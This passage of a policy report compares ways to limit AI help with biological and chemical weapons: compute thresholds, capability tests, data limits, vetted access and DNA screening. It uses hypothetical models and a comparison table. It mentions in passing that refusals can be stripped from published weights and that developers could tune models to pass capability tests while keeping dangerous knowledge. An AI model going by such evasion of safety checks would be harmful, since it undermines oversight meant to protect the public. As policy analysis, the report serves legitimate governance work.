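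China may do more than the United States to slow the release of open weights. In October 2026 its government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The thresholds for advanced models include 10^26 training operations, two trillion parameters and a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). Kimi K3 exceeds the parameter threshold. The controls would apply to the technology but not to its use through APIs, websites and apps, which is similar to how ECCN 4E091 worked.

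The public consultation ran until 15 November, four days before the American entry for weights disappeared. It was still unclear how the licensing rules would apply to weights that a developer publishes openly. If the rules required permission to publish them, amateurs might have to wait longer for the next leading open model, but they could still use the ones already online.

### Regulating models by what they can do

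A rule based on capability would target the danger itself. If a model could greatly help someone make a weapon, its developer would have to make it safe or withhold it, whether the model was large or small, open or closed. If tests showed that the model could not give that much help, the developer could publish it.

Such a rule could also cover Birch, the small hypothetical model of protein and gene sequences that falls below every general compute threshold. NTIA's definition of an open model required tens of billions of parameters, and biological design tools that large were only beginning to appear in 2024. NTIA still thought a sufficiently capable tool of any size deserved attention.

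Under some proposals, a model's capabilities would help determine how its developer may release it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tiers based on "demonstrated safety and contextual risk". Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* favours stricter conditions for more advanced models, and suggests that some weights might eventually be available only to verified users. The risk tiers in the EU's Code of Practice are the closest existing equivalent, although developers set those tiers themselves.

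The capability is hard to measure. By a standard statistical calculation, a laboratory trial like Active Site's would need about 640 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of novices' success rate on the core tasks. That is more than four times as many as took part in Active Site's trial. Few developers could run such a trial before each release, and the smaller companies that make biology models would struggle most. Written tests are quicker, but they may exaggerate what a novice could do in a laboratory.

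Results can also go out of date without any change to the model's weights. Someone may connect the model to new software, or use a chatbot to operate a biology tool that a beginner could not use alone. Johns Hopkins observed in 2024 that the small studies published by then had not assessed such combinations.

Courts would also need a clear line. A developer could read a phrase such as "substantially lowering the barrier" and know what to worry about, but not whether it had broken the law. The White House review has a similar problem. Ramkumar reports that developers and officials might disagree about which models have state-of-the-art hacking abilities. Such disagreement causes confusion in a voluntary scheme, but a company facing prosecution could argue that the law had not given it fair warning.

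A law could instead set a maximum score on a named test of dangerous knowledge. That would be easy to apply, but developers could train their models to score below the limit while leaving most of the knowledge in place. Publishing the questions would make this easier and might show attackers what to ask, but if the questions were secret, developers would be unsure whether they had complied. A more practical law might require an independent evaluator to follow a set procedure and explain the result, since judges are used to deciding whether a company followed a procedure and acted reasonably.

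### Computing power as a stand-in

Because capability is hard to measure, legislators have often used training computation instead. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and a regulator can check it without asking the model dangerous questions. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of more than 95% between models' training computation and their scores on standard tests.

In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf and colleagues reject this reasoning. They argue that compute thresholds "falsely correlate" computation with capability, and that developers have matched large models with far less compute. They also note that almost no model exceeded the 10^26 threshold when they wrote in 2024.

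Epoch AI's figures support much of this criticism. Its estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, and the score ranges of the three newer models overlap.

| Model | Released | Training operations | Capability score | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (US state laws)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 | Yes | Yes |
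| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 | Yes | No |
| Kimi K2.5 (open weights) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 | No | No |

Kimi K2.5 scored about the same as Grok 4 with roughly an eighty-sixth of the computation. The EU threshold covers GPT-4, which is far less capable, and misses Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download. (The Commission could still designate it.)

These figures do not contradict the correlation that Hendrycks and colleagues cite. That correlation covers models spanning fifteen orders of magnitude, and a hundredfold difference is small on that scale. But under a law with a fixed threshold, a difference that size can determine whether a model is regulated at all.

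The problem gets worse as training becomes more efficient. In Pilz and colleagues' model, a given amount of money buys more computation over time, and a given amount of computation produces better performance. Together, these improvements cut the cost of training an image classifier to a given accuracy from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

Cheaper chips let more developers afford 10^26 operations, and a fixed threshold still covers those developers. But better algorithms let a developer reach the same performance with fewer operations, so the model may fall below the threshold. In image recognition, the computation needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. If language models improved at that rate, a capability that first took 10^26 operations would take about 10^25 after two and a half years and 10^24 after five. If the computation a dollar buys also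 doubled every two years, the cost of training a model with that capability would fall from $100 million to about $4 million in the first two and a half years.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that developers increasingly improve models by designing them better and running them more efficiently. A rule about training operations does not account for gains made after training.

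Compute thresholds can still identify the developers who should test for new dangers first. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to appear first in models from the companies that spend most on computation, because efficiency gains help those companies as well. A threshold is much less useful for showing that a model below it is safe, especially a year or two later.

Governments can also restrict chips. Hendrycks and colleagues want officials to track advanced chips, and suggest that the chips could report their location and shut down if smuggled. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reports that the November 2026 rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. Neither measure affects an amateur who downloads a finished model.

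### Controlling the training data

Khlaaf and colleagues would rather control training data. In their view, AI's hardware and software are fairly ordinary, and a model's distinguishing feature is what it has learned. Export rules already cover some sensitive data, so officials could build on those. Khlaaf and colleagues are mainly concerned with military surveillance and targeting, and they want above all to keep personal data out of commercial models. But their reasoning also applies to laboratory data on dangerous pathogens.

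Leaving such data out of training is harder to undo than teaching a model to refuse, because someone would have to find the missing data and train the model on it. That would be difficult for an amateur if the data were well guarded. But leaving out information that is in ordinary textbooks achieves little and would make the model less useful to students and doctors.

Data controls probably suit biology models best. A model like Birch learns from large specialised datasets, and relatively few laboratories can produce new ones. In January 2025, BIS restricted instruments that generate such data. The benefit is less certain for general chatbots, because much of what helps a novice is ordinary advice on why cells die or a reaction fails. NTIA expected future models to be riskier if developers trained them on confidential or carefully selected CBRN data, so those datasets would be a reasonable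 place to start.

### Vetting the users

Several groups that oppose broad export controls would rather regulate AI models at the point of use. Truth on the Market argues that the companies providing access to models are often best placed to act against misuse. The International Center for Law & Economics thinks the debate overstates the importance of chips and neglects cloud services, APIs, identity systems and monitoring.

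A company could let anyone ask ordinary questions but require proof of identity and a legitimate purpose for questions about advanced virology. This would fit the risk from non-experts much better than the June 2026 order did. A vaccine researcher in Oxford could qualify, while an American with no reason to ask about nerve agents would be refused. The company could also identify a verified user to the police.

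NTIA describes arrangements in which developers share weights with vetted researchers but not with the public. This preserves some of the research benefit of open weights, though every copy creates another chance of a leak.

Vetting can miss dangerous users, because people borrow identities and a genuine student may have bad intentions. Strict checks would also exclude some honest users, particularly independent researchers and people in poorer countries whose institutions the company does not recognise. Vetting works only while the company controls the model. If an open model of similar quality is available, the people most likely to fail the checks have the best reason to switch to it.

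### DNA orders and laboratory equipment

An attacker still has to make the weapon. NTIA pointed out that getting design information may not be the greatest obstacle, because producing a pathogen, toxin or chemical agent takes expertise and equipment.

DNA synthesis screening addresses one part of that work. A company that makes DNA to order compares each requested sequence with those of known pathogens, and refuses or investigates suspicious orders. It doesn't have to judge how capable any AI model is. Hendrycks and colleagues cite this screening as a precedent for how AI companies should handle dangerous requests.

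Screening fails if a customer whom one seller refuses can buy from another that does not check. It also does not stop someone from growing a pathogen from a natural sample or building a chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. A biology model might help a specialist design a sequence that does not resemble anything on the screening list. This is less of a concern with novices, who are more likely to try to copy something known.

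Equipment is harder to control because thousands of universities, breweries and small companies use incubators and fermenters. Requiring every domestic buyer to get a licence would burden many people to find very few attackers. Controls on scarce materials are more practical, especially for radiological weapons, which require a radioactive source.

### Four cases compared

The options can be compared by applying them to four cases:

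- A foreign novice uses Alder, the closed American chatbot, under a false name.
- Someone downloads Cedar, the French model with published weights, and removes its refusals.
- A company plans to release Birch, the small biology model.
- An American novice in Ohio uses Alder.

| Control | Closed model used from abroad (Alder) | Open-weight model (Cedar) | Small biology model (Birch) | Non-expert at home |
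|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export control on weights | Fails, because the file stays where it is; may deter theft | Fails if the law exempts publication | Covers private copies sent abroad if the list includes them | Fails, because nothing crosses a border |
| Capability rule for developers | Works if the tests are reliable | Works before release, if the developer is within reach | Works if the rule includes specialised models | Works if the tests are reliable |
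| Compute threshold | Covers the largest models | Covers Cedar, but misses efficient rivals | Fails without a separate, lower threshold | Depends on which model he uses |
| Limits on training data | Removes some specialist knowledge | Still helps after someone removes the refusals | Probably the best fit | Removes some specialist knowledge |
| Vetted access | Works if the identity checks do | Fails after publication | Works if the company keeps the weights private | Works if the checks include Americans |
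| DNA synthesis screening | Helps if foreign sellers screen | Helps whichever model he used | Weaker against unfamiliar sequences | Helps if domestic sellers screen |
| Equipment controls | May stop some purchases from abroad | May stop some purchases from abroad | May stop some purchases from abroad | Fail unless they cover domestic sales |

An export control on weights could stop Cedar's release only if a government required permission to publish. In the United States, that requirement would again raise the unresolved question of free speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) finds it unclear whether weights count as speech, but calls for First Amendment protections in any licensing scheme regardless. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.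 The last chokepoint for keeping an open model from amateurs comes just before its developer publishes the weights.

Of the options that regulate models, only a capability rule could work in all four cases. It can also fail in the most ways. The tests may miss a danger, the developer may choose a limit that suits itself, or a company outside the law's reach may publish a similar model. Compute thresholds can help regulators decide which large developers to check first, but they need a different trigger for Birch, such as whether its developer trained it on data about dangerous pathogens.

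Once Cedar is online, no rule about models can stop someone from using it. The remaining safeguards are any filtering its developer did of the training data, checks on the things an attacker must buy, and ordinary police work. Governments could improve DNA screening without waiting for better evidence of how much models help novices. Even if models help them less than people fear, better screening would still make it harder for a trained biologist to order a dangerous sequence.
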